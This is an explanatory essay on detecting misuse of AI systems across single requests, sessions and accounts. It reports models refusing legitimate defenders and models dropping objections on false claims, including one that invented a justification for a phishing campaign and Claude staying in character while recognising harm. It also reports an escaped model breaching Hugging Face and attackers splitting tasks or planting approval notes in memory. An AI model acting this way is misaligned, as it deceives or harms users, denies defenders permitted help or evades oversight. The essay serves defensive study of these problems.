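# Detecting misuse of AI systems from single requests and from whole tasks

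## Why one request says little about its purpose

Misuse detection means finding out which users of an AI system are trying to do harm with it. Providers are the companies that run the models and can see the traffic to them. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run monitors (separate systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and flag suspected misuse), and employ people to review what the monitors flag. The model, the monitors and the reviewers all have to infer a user's purpose from text, and a single request (one message or instruction) often contains very little evidence of it.

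In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site's software, or may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with clicks that no interested customer made. The request and the click are the same in both cases. A single false click also does almost no damage, because the harm from click fraud comes from many clicks added together.

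Security work has the same difficulty, with more at stake. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might write to fix the flaws or an intruder to exploit them. Such requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to stop intruders have long hindered people working in good faith.

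Some single requests do reveal their purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, contrasts a user who asks how to whittle a knife with one who asks how to whittle a knife to kill a sister. But a careful misuser leaves out the motive or invents an acceptable one. For this reason, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, grade a request's technical content instead of inferring intent. They use five criteria: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. They acknowledge that a framework that grades requests one at a time will miss a serious attack built from a series of requests that each contribute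 little.

### What each judge can see

Evidence about purpose exists at several levels, and the judges don't all have the same access to them. The table shows the evidence about the button at five levels, using invented details.

| Level | What it might show about the button | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| One message | An instruction to click | The model, a monitor, a human reviewer |
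| Session (one continuous conversation or agent run) | The page is a test copy of a shop, or a wall of advertisements | The model, and any monitor or reviewer with the full transcript |
| Project | A test plan and a list of bugs, or a list of advertisements with a daily quota of clicks | All three, but only as far as the user has opened the files to the AI system |
| One user's history | A few clicks after each software release, or thousands every day | The provider's monitors and reviewers; the model only if it has a memory of earlier sessions |
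| Many accounts | Unrelated firms testing their own sites, or two hundred accounts clicking on the same advertisements | The provider's monitors and reviewers |

The model that answers has the narrowest view, since it normally starts afresh with each session. A monitor's view is chosen by its designers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by its view, how often it gives a score and how it computes that score. A stateful monitor, which uses evidence from earlier sessions to judge new ones, can reach the lower rows of the table. Human reviewers could in principle open any record the provider holds, but there are far too many to read, and Sumers and colleagues add that letting people read traffic no classifier has flagged raises privacy concerns. Reviewers therefore mostly read what an automated system has selected or, at Anthropic,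 summarised for them.

Quite possibly, nobody sees the whole task, meaning everything a user does with AI towards one goal. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that different parts of a task can go to different models, so no single provider need hold all of them. Even within its own records, a provider can only guess which requests come from the same user, because one person may hold many accounts and a whole office may share one. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the requests that a provider can link through accounts, timing and other metadata from the requests whose answers actually reach the same person or group.

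When Claude can't tell why a user is asking, Anthropic advises it to imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users and choose the answer that works best across all of them. The answer is then more like a policy than a judgment about one person. Claude can probably say which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, because most of the 1,000 users are curious or careful and the rest gain little. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the result. This is a sensible way to decide when the sender's purpose is unknown, but it gives a misuser the same answer as everyone else. Anthropic accepts this limit and tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard and need not act as the last one.

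### How much there is to read and how much it reveals

lemonhope (2023) wrote in *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, that malice is easier to recognise in a function than in a line of code, in a file than in a function, and in a repository (the full collection of a project's code) than in a file. This claim turned out to be ambiguous. A commenter, tay, could not make sense of it and thought a single line was easier to judge, because analysing a whole function takes far more work. A reader of one line can rule out a few kinds of threat but learns nothing about the others. A wider definition of misuse needs a wider context, and without that context the judgement is impossible rather than just harder.

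lemonhope replied that the claim was about guessing intent: someone whom you ask to build an entire app has a better idea of your purpose than someone whom you ask for one line, much as a lab manager knows more about what is going on than a lab assistant.

tay was talking about how much there is to read, which determines how much work a judgement takes, while lemonhope was talking about how much evidence the material contains, which determines how good the judgement can be. The exchange looks like a disagreement because the two often increase together, but they don't have to. A session of several hundred messages about the layout of a web page takes a long time to read and may reveal nothing about the purpose of the site. But if the same user mentioned last week that the target company doesn't know about the "test", that one sentence takes almost no time to read and may settle the matter.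 A monitor needs context that bears on purpose, and length is a poor guide to whether it has that.

lemonhope's ladder also has a top rung, as another example in the same post shows. Code that checks whether your own firewall is set up correctly is identical to code that checks whether someone else's is set up badly. Here even the finished program, read from end to end, does not reveal the purpose, because the missing fact is who owns the firewall and no amount of code contains it. The post's conclusion, that nobody can tell whether a single query is malicious, is too strong as it stands (the knife and the sister are a counterexample), but it holds for a large class of dual-use requests.

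### Harmful combinations of harmless parts

In the click farm the requests are all alike and the harm is in the number of them. A harmful task can also consist of different parts that each look innocent, and researchers call the splitting of a task in this way decomposition. Pramod and colleagues define it formally. Let *h* be a harmful goal and *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ the requests that a user sends. The requests are a decomposition of *h* if

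*q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*,

where ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". Together the parts achieve the goal, and no part does so alone.

The definition does not require each part to seem harmless. A request for obviously malicious code that still needs a delivery method would satisfy it. Sun and colleagues close this gap in their own collection of tasks by including a task only if a model refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own model cannot complete it without help, and a classifier that reads each part alone should let every part through.

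Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) generalize this argument in *LLM Censorship*. They treat a filter as a rule that checks one text at a time and replaces it with a refusal unless it belongs to a permitted set. Any complex harmful text consists of pieces and a structure that joins them. The pieces have ordinary uses, so a filter that blocked them all would make the model nearly useless. A user who knows the structure can therefore collect the pieces in separate sessions and assemble them elsewhere. The user then has a text that the filter would have refused, even though it classified every exchange correctly, so a more accurate filter of the same kind would not help.

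The conclusion follows only if the user knows the structure and which pieces to ask for, and if the filter has no access to the other pieces. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a model that will print any letter of the alphabet lets a user assemble any text, but a user who can do that already had the text. The argument therefore shows that harmful combinations are possible, but not how often they give anyone an ability they lacked, which the researchers say has to be assessed case by case. They also expect methods that draw on several sources of information, such as a model's inputs and outputs together, to remain vulnerable. That is right so long as the method handles one exchange at a time, but it does not automatically apply to a monitor that has access to the other pieces through a record of earlier sessions. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with controls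 on access and monitoring of users.

A sequel, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replaced the question of whether any one answer was forbidden with a measure of what all the answers together gave away. Take a question whose correct answer a user should not learn. If the user's confidence in that answer is *p* before the exchange and *p′* after it, the leak is

*p′* × log(*p′* / *p*).

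The factor in front makes the measure depend on the final value as well as the ratio. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold. In experiments on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, small models learned more by asking a larger model innocuous questions than by using a standard jailbreak, a prompt meant to force out a forbidden answer. The difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons, and the safety filter flagged the innocuous questions less often. The team also proved that any defence which guarantees a limit on the leak must make the model less useful to honest users, since they and malicious users can need the same information.

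Blocking one necessary piece of a harmful task is enough to stop the task, but it also turns away honest users who want that piece. Sun and colleagues broke 91 tasks that models refuse into 365 pieces of functionality and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, about 31 for each. This is a constructed benchmark, so the ratio doesn't measure real traffic. It does show that a classifier of single requests could recognise every piece without error and still fail to identify which users meant harm.

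### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even when requests carry some signal, it is hard to use because misuse is rare. Suppose that a provider handles one million sessions and that 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful. That share is the base rate, and it gives 100 harmful sessions. A monitor flags 80 of these, so its recall, the share of harmful sessions that it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags, is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%. A reviewer would open about 126 flagged sessions for each harmful one, and reviewing all of them at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

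In general, with a base rate π,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

When π is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Perfect recall would add only 20 true alarms and raise precision to 1%. For half the flags to be right at 80% recall, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 12,500 harmless sessions.

Researchers often report a different number, the AUC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC is a fair measure of how well a monitor ranks cases, but it does not depend on the base rate. If one session in ten were harmful, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 90% and the same AUC as before. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect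 of the base rate on a related problem, detecting AI agents (models that work in steps with tools such as a browser) that an outsider has taken over through planted instructions. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, the same detector would reach a precision of roughly 0.80 on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean sessions. Test sets with such high attack rates are common. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

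Judging a flag without considering how rare harmful cases are is what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions by AI models before they happen, accounts for rarity by computing precision, the share of flags that are right, at a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least 75% of the bad cases and has a precision of at least 70%. This improves on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, but a monitor that just met the standard would have a precision below 0.3% if 1 case in 10,000 were harmful.

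False alarms affect people doing legitimate work. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity risk and warned before its release that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Adding up weak evidence

Looking beyond one request can help because weak signals accumulate. Suppose again that 1 user in 10,000 is a misuser, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a misuser as from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, one such request doubles the odds that the user is a misuser, from 1 to 9,999 up to 2 to 9,999. The probability rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is still too low to act on. Ten such requests, if they are independent of one another, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the probability rises to about 9%. A flag from the monitor in the earlier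 example multiplies the odds by only 80 (a recall of 80% divided by a false-positive rate of 1%), so its precision is less than a tenth of that.

Independence here means that once we know which kind of user is writing, seeing one request doesn't help us predict the next. Real requests are rarely independent. A developer stuck on one error may ask about it ten times in different words, and those ten requests provide little more evidence than one. Requests can also provide more evidence together than independence would imply. lemonhope gives the example of a shopper who buys duct tape, zip ties, prepaid phones and very large sacks. Each purchase is normal, but the four together are more alarming than multiplying the separate suspicions would suggest. lemonhope adds that if the purchases come one after another, the shop will notice only if it can recognise the customer, keeps a log, and is willing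 to connect the purchases and act on them.

A harder problem is that legitimate users differ, and some have good reason to send suspicious requests. Security testers, for example, attack computer systems with the owners' permission, using the same steps as an intruder. If there were ten such testers for every misuser, and each sent suspicious requests exactly as often as a misuser does, at most one in eleven of those requests would come from a misuser.

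| Suspicious requests from one user | Probability of misuse, no testers | Probability of misuse, ten testers per misuser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 15 | 77% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 99% | 9.1% |

Twenty requests would make misuse nearly certain if there were no testers, but with testers the probability approaches 1 in 11 and goes no higher, however many more requests arrive. The request history separates both groups from ordinary users, but it can't separate misusers from testers, because both are equally likely to send each request (a likelihood ratio of 1). The rarity of a request among the general public is therefore a poor guide to its purpose. Linder and colleagues use low frequency among legitimate users as a weak sign of malice, but they note that many legitimate tasks are also rare and suggest that the ratio of offensive to defensive use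 may matter more.

Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for traffic from many accounts. They describe two situations in which a provider's records are identical, down to the wording, order and grouping of the requests. In the first, several accounts pass their answers to a single party, who completes a harmful task. In the second, the accounts belong to strangers and no harm results. A monitor that uses only those records must act the same way in both, however much computing power it has. To tell them apart, a provider needs information that the requests do not contain, such as a verified identity or, for the security tester, proof that the system's owner has agreed to the test.

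## Real cases in which the purpose showed only across many requests

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that intruders were using Claude to break into computer networks, and it concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that they targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Most of the individual steps resembled what security testers do for their clients.

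### The espionage campaign of 2025

The intruders had built a program that ran Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and executes software. After a human operator entered a target, the program divided the attack into small technical tasks, handed them to separate copies of Claude, stored the results and chose the next step. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic has not published the prompts, but its account of the campaign's six phases shows roughly what reached the model, so readers can compare each phase with a legitimate security test.

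| Phase | What Claude received | Would an authorised test explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The target and the story about defensive testing | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | The target's computers, services and login systems | Yes |
| Finding weaknesses | Flaws in those systems and the results of trying them | Yes |
| Moving through the network | Passwords from inside the network and the systems that accepted them | Usually |
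| Collecting data | User accounts and company secrets, to sort by intelligence value | Hardly |
| Writing up | A record of the whole intrusion | Yes, since testers write reports too |

The cover story becomes less plausible towards the end. A tester normally stops after showing that the data was within reach, so a request to rank a company's secrets by their intelligence value is hard to explain. Anthropic's report is not quite consistent about how much context Claude had. It describes Claude as carrying out individual steps without access to the wider malicious context, but also as keeping its working context across sessions over several days and documenting whole attacks. Claude probably often knew a lot about one intrusion and nothing about the others. It also could not check whether the target had agreed to a test, and the technical details could not settle that, as with lemonhope's firewall.

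Anthropic's investigators could look across accounts. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, described their findings to Congress in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The intruders used a network of accounts, each with its own copies of Claude working on parts of attacks on different targets. Graham said that the parts often seemed benign separately but formed a malicious pattern together. The investigators could also see the disguised connections behind the accounts and that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, took a lunch break, and stopped for national holidays.

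At its peak the campaign produced thousands of requests, often several per second. That rate shows that a program was sending them, but honest security firms automate their tests too. The list of targets is better evidence of misuse. A tester with permission from about thirty companies and government agencies in several countries would have little reason to reach Claude through a hidden network of accounts.

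It is less clear what raised the first alarm. Anthropic's report attributes detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". Graham testified that one of the company's automated systems, which include classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules (searches for known patterns of text or code), set off an immediate human investigation. Both accounts can be true even if no system had yet joined the sessions together. Suppose that each request has a small, independent chance *q* of setting off an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm in *n* requests is then

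1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.1%, 3,000 requests would set off at least one alarm 95% of the time. A long campaign therefore tends to set off even a monitor that reads one request at a time. A long honest test does too, so an investigator needs to see the other accounts and targets to tell the two apart. The evidence from many accounts established what the campaign was, but Anthropic has published nothing showing that this evidence also raised the first alarm.

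Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. It then investigated for another ten days, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and using Claude to analyse the data. Some accounts may therefore have stayed active for about three weeks. During the campaign, the intruders took passwords and private data, set up hidden accounts for later access and apparently passed that access on to other teams. Anthropic has not said when the break-ins happened, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them faster detection would have prevented. It has since improved its classifiers and begun to prototype early detection of autonomous attacks.

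### Criticism of the disclosure

Security specialists objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out of its report. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let a victim recognise an attack. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that other organisations therefore could not find out whether the same campaign had hit them. Beaumont added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed.

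Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others under sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. This answers the criticism that nobody could act on the findings, but it doesn't help organisations outside those agreements.

Others doubted how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often humans had to step in. Klein agreed that the operation was not fully automatic. People had built the controlling program, which was the hardest part, and they reviewed Claude's results before the next step. Anthropic's web summary under the same title (2025) at first gave the speed as thousands of requests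 per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error matters because the request rate was part of the evidence that a program was doing the work.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that the attackers wanted to be seen, because state hackers with private models of their own had little reason to use a closely watched American one. If so, their detection within two weeks is weak evidence of how long a group that was trying to hide could go undetected. Graham, however, testified that the hackers made great efforts to conceal their work. Only Anthropic has the records that could settle the question, and outsiders can't check how its investigators combined the evidence.

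### Fake newsrooms, a purchasing office and a dating service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists technical indicators for many of them. In one case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Operations that don't involve hacking may contain no malicious code to recognise.

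A French advertising agency used a single Claude account to write and rewrite political articles for about seventy invented news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in some twenty languages. A typical request asked for an article of a fixed length in a fixed format, which any online publisher might want. But the account's history showed that the agency had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic says that evidence on the public web exposed the network. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

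That clue came from outside the provider's own records. It was weak evidence alone, because honest newspapers also publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other when they take them from the same wire service. The case became strong when investigators found that the sites shared hosting, that the agency had registered their web addresses within ten weeks, and that the journalists named on the articles did not exist. The articles appeared in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so at least eleven weeks passed before the operation ended. The delay seems to have done limited harm, since most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers.

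In the second case, one user's history was enough to show the purpose. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes, merge price lists and draft tender documents. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane". But the user also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director, which acknowledged that European trade controls blocked direct supply and explained how the goods would reach Russia through another country. Emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation.

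The briefings were the most revealing evidence in this case. A monitor could have added up hundreds of requests for quotes without learning much, but comparing one briefing with one email to a supplier exposes the deception. Anthropic does not say which of them, if either, first drew its attention. Even with the full history, the investigators could not confirm whether the final customer for some orders had any connection with the Russian government or its defence industry.

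The third case is a fraud in which, according to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception. A Chinese app studio ran more than twenty dating apps on which Claude played many of the people users could meet. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 such characters, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's standing instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. They included a rule that characters never admit to being automated, but a role-play service may also have such a rule to keep its characters in role. The operation was a fraud because the studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for messages. To recognize this, a monitor would have had to know about the advertising and the charges, which were not visible in the chats.

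Anthropic's claim that the exchanges did not reveal the deception is slightly too strong. In a few of the conversations it sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway. More context would not necessarily have helped in those conversations, because Claude did not act on the evidence it already had. The investigators could draw on the studio's developer documents, which described a feature that was active only while an app store was reviewing the app. They could also link the accounts, most of which belonged to networks that resell access to Claude. Anthropic often shuts such accounts for abusing its access rules, whatever their owners use them for.

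### The Las Vegas explosion

In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. He shot himself just before the explosion. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, and Fortune (2025) reported that their review found questions about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, he asked a series of questions about explosive materials the day before he rented the truck. He asked how much Tannerite, a brand of rifle target that explodes when shot, a person may legally buy in Colorado, and which pistol could set it off.

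A monitor could not reasonably flag the question about fireworks. Most people who ask whether something is legal intend to obey the law, and many of them ask about fireworks. Hunters and sport shooters have everyday reasons to ask about the speed of ammunition. Exploding targets are a narrower subject, but they are sold for sport, and a careful buyer would likely ask about the legal limit. The pistol question deserves the most attention because it concerns how to set off an explosive. It might justify a slightly higher score for the user, or a cautious answer. Alerting a human reviewer based on that question alone would mostly flag people who own such targets.

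The questions are more suspicious together, but less so than they may seem, because people who shoot at exploding targets also have a reason to ask about ammunition, so innocent users often ask about both. Asking about fireworks as well adds a little suspicion. Without figures for how many people ask about all three subjects, the numbers here can only be illustrative. Suppose a service has 100 million users, one of them is planning such an attack, and 1 in 100,000 of the others asks about all three subjects within a week. A monitor that flags the combination would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the attacker. If the combination were a hundred times rarer, the monitor would still flag about ten innocent people.

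Even if reviewers read a thousand histories, they might not identify the attacker, because his questions may not have set him apart. A reporter from the Review-Journal later put Livelsberger's 22 questions to ChatGPT and received detailed answers to 21. ChatGPT refused the other, about ammunition, as a violation of its usage policies. The reporter was an innocent user with exactly the same questions, so a monitor that had only the questions would have to treat the two users alike, although the test does not prove what ChatGPT told Livelsberger. Livelsberger explained his purpose in notes he left behind, in which he called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country. If he had also asked ChatGPT about the hotel or its crowds, a monitor that read his whole history would have had much better grounds for an alert.

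### What published cases leave out

Livelsberger's questions became public because police searched his devices, but most published cases come from the providers, who choose which ones to describe. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report, and that they are not typical misuse. It has also analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this sample also includes only accounts that it caught. Recall remains unknown because no provider can count the cases that its monitors missed.

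Some cases escape a provider's own monitoring for a time. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic from an outside investigative project, All Eyes on Wagner. Most of the material looked as if an ordinary local journalist had written it. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Published cases are probably unrepresentative in two ways. They exaggerate how often the purpose is spread over many requests, because providers seldom write up a crude request that the model refused. They also omit misusers who left no recognisable pattern, who would be the hardest test of whether wider context helps detection.

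A task can also continue where the provider can't see it after the provider bans the account. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) cites Klein as saying that some actors moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system was already designed to run locally on other models.

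Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, observes that AI companies are becoming unlikely intelligence agencies. They also have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, which is a reason to read their accounts with some caution. The 2026 report does include failures, which counts in its favour. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

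Hindsight is harder to correct for, because once a reader knows that a purchasing manager was evading trade controls, every request for a quote looks sinister. A fair test would set the rule in advance, apply it to all accounts and count the innocent users it flagged. Incident reports rarely include that count or the number of accounts that investigators examined and cleared. One figure in the 2026 report comes close. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had chosen to search there because it was already suspicious.

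## When the user supplies the context: false claims by criminals and refusals of defenders

A user can also supply context by explaining what a request is for. The explanation helps only if it is true, and a model usually can't check it. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they were testing defences, and an honest tester would have said the same. A model that accepts such explanations too readily helps criminals, but ignoring them means turning away people who protect computer systems. Evidence of both errors appeared in the summer of 2026.

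### Claims that models accepted

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of prompt logs from machines that criminals had used. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the user's computer. The criminals had exposed them online through their own security mistakes, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Because the logs did not come from a provider, they can include misuse that no provider noticed.

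Talos concluded that guardrails, meaning a model's trained refusals and the filters around it, "did not provide much protection". Users often claimed to own the system they were attacking, or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws). In many cases the model went ahead without asking for proof. Talos found no sophisticated technical tricks. The guardrails also failed to stop work that users spread over several sessions and files. The operators of one attack toolkit, Hephaestus, divided their campaigns among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

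In one case, the model already had enough context, so more would not have helped. An operator was building a system to send tens of millions of people a notice about their accounts on a social site. The model objected that the recipients had never joined the site and that the message was close to phishing. When the operator replied that the recipients were former users, the model withdrew its objection and invented a reason why the address lists carried the names of other companies. It had just been discussing those names, which contradicted the operator's claim, yet it gave the unsupported claim more weight than the evidence in the files.

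In another case, a user who claimed to be testing the protection of a home network asked for software that floods a target with traffic. The model delivered the basic tool and began to object only during later troubleshooting, probably because the number of connected devices had become suspiciously large. The user seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

Models sometimes refused to proceed without proof. In one set of 64 sessions, an assistant refused to attack a working website without written authorisation, yet in other sessions it started testing passwords after a short claim of ownership. Talos does not say how many logs it collected or how often models refused, so its study can't be used to calculate a success rate for false claims. The sample consists of people careless enough to expose their logs, and some of them may have been honest, since Talos found it difficult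 to tell criminals from testers working for a client. Still, the study shows that simple claims have worked on several leading tools.

### A breach investigation that guardrails blocked

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on the company's own machines. They used AI agents to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

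Retellings have added to this account. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes a single "primary cloud LLM" that refused the work, and says that the change of model delayed the response. Hugging Face refers to several models without naming them, mentions no delay, and does not specify whether the models refused or separate filters stopped the requests. According to Talos, the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which its guardrails had been deliberately removed.

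Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction defenders face when guardrails interfere with legitimate work. Attackers can avoid it by choosing a model that does not refuse, as one user in the prompt logs did. Hugging Face draws the same contrast between defenders and attackers, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders, using 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave evasive help in 12.2% of the conversations. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software. The models refused no requests for log analysis, the task that Hugging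 Face needed, presumably because ordinary logs contain much less attack code.

Requests stating that the work was authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than the rest (11.6%). This may be because users mention permission mainly when a task is sensitive, so the researchers reworded refused requests to leave the statement out. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the statement itself provoked refusals, although part of the fall may be luck, since a model's answers vary between attempts and some refused requests would have succeeded unchanged on a second try.

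The models refused 50% of requests that combined a statement of permission with words such as "exploit", compared with 28.7% of requests with such words alone. The 50% figure is the most striking in the paper but also the weakest, because the paper's percentages imply that only about ten conversations fell into the combined group. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, so none of these rates describes current models.

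Claims of permission worked for criminals and backfired for students, but the two studies are hard to compare directly. The students' conversations had a single turn, while many of the criminals could argue with a model over a long session. Talos also selected cases to describe, whereas Campbell and colleagues counted every conversation. Both results are what one would expect from models that react to how a request sounds and have no good way to judge whether a claim is true. Such a model will help some criminals and refuse some defenders, and making it stricter or more lenient reduces one error but increases the other. Biasini, who had hoped for more protection, conceded that the models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for security flaws for a living.

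### Asserted, observed and verified context

A better judgement takes into account where the context comes from. Asserted context is what the user says. Observed context is what the model can see directly in files, the target and its tool results. Verified context is what the provider has checked, such as the user's identity, employer or permission to do a particular job.

Suppose a user asks an agent to try to break into a dental clinic's booking site and report the weaknesses, and that one in ten people who send such a request is an intruder. The table uses invented figures to show how a single piece of evidence would change that 10%.

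| Evidence | Kind of context | Share of honest testers with this evidence | Share of intruders with this evidence | Chance that the user is an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that the clinic approved the test | Asserted | 80% | 95% | 12% |
| The project contains the site's source code and years of changes to it | Observed | 60% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The server belongs to a company that the user never mentioned | Observed | 5% | 50% | 53% |
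| The provider has checked the user's identity and employer | Verified | 70% | 10% | 1.6% |
| The clinic has confirmed the test to the provider | Verified | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The user's claim to have permission is almost no evidence of it, because an intruder can make the claim as easily as a tester can. The claim even counts slightly against the user, since nearly every intruder has a reason to mention permission, while some honest testers don't think to. A model may therefore be right to raise its estimate that the user is an intruder a little, but a rise from 10% to 12% would not justify nearly doubling the refusal rate.

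A user's claim is more useful when the model can test it. If the user says the address leads to a practice copy of the booking site, the agent can look for real patients' appointments there. In one case that Talos describes, a user kept calling the work a competition exercise while the assistant looked for ways into live surveillance-camera services. Competitions normally provide systems built for the purpose, so real camera feeds were strong evidence against the user's claim. The assistant still carried out more than 4,200 actions across two sessions.

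Context that the model reads in a file is still an assertion, not an observation, if the user could have written it. This applies to a letter of permission in the project folder and to the memory that some assistants carry from one session to the next. One fraudster in the logs had stored a note in this memory stating that all targets were approved in advance. In every later session, the model received the note as background information, although nobody had checked it.

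Honest users also put such documents in their files. One workspace in the logs contained detailed rules for a private bug bounty run through the company Bugcrowd, which listed permitted and forbidden targets and limited the kinds of test. Talos judged that the workspace's owner appeared to be a legitimate researcher, and the model cooperated. The rules could not prove permission, since only Bugcrowd or its client could confirm that, but the model could use them to identify which targets and tests were off limits.

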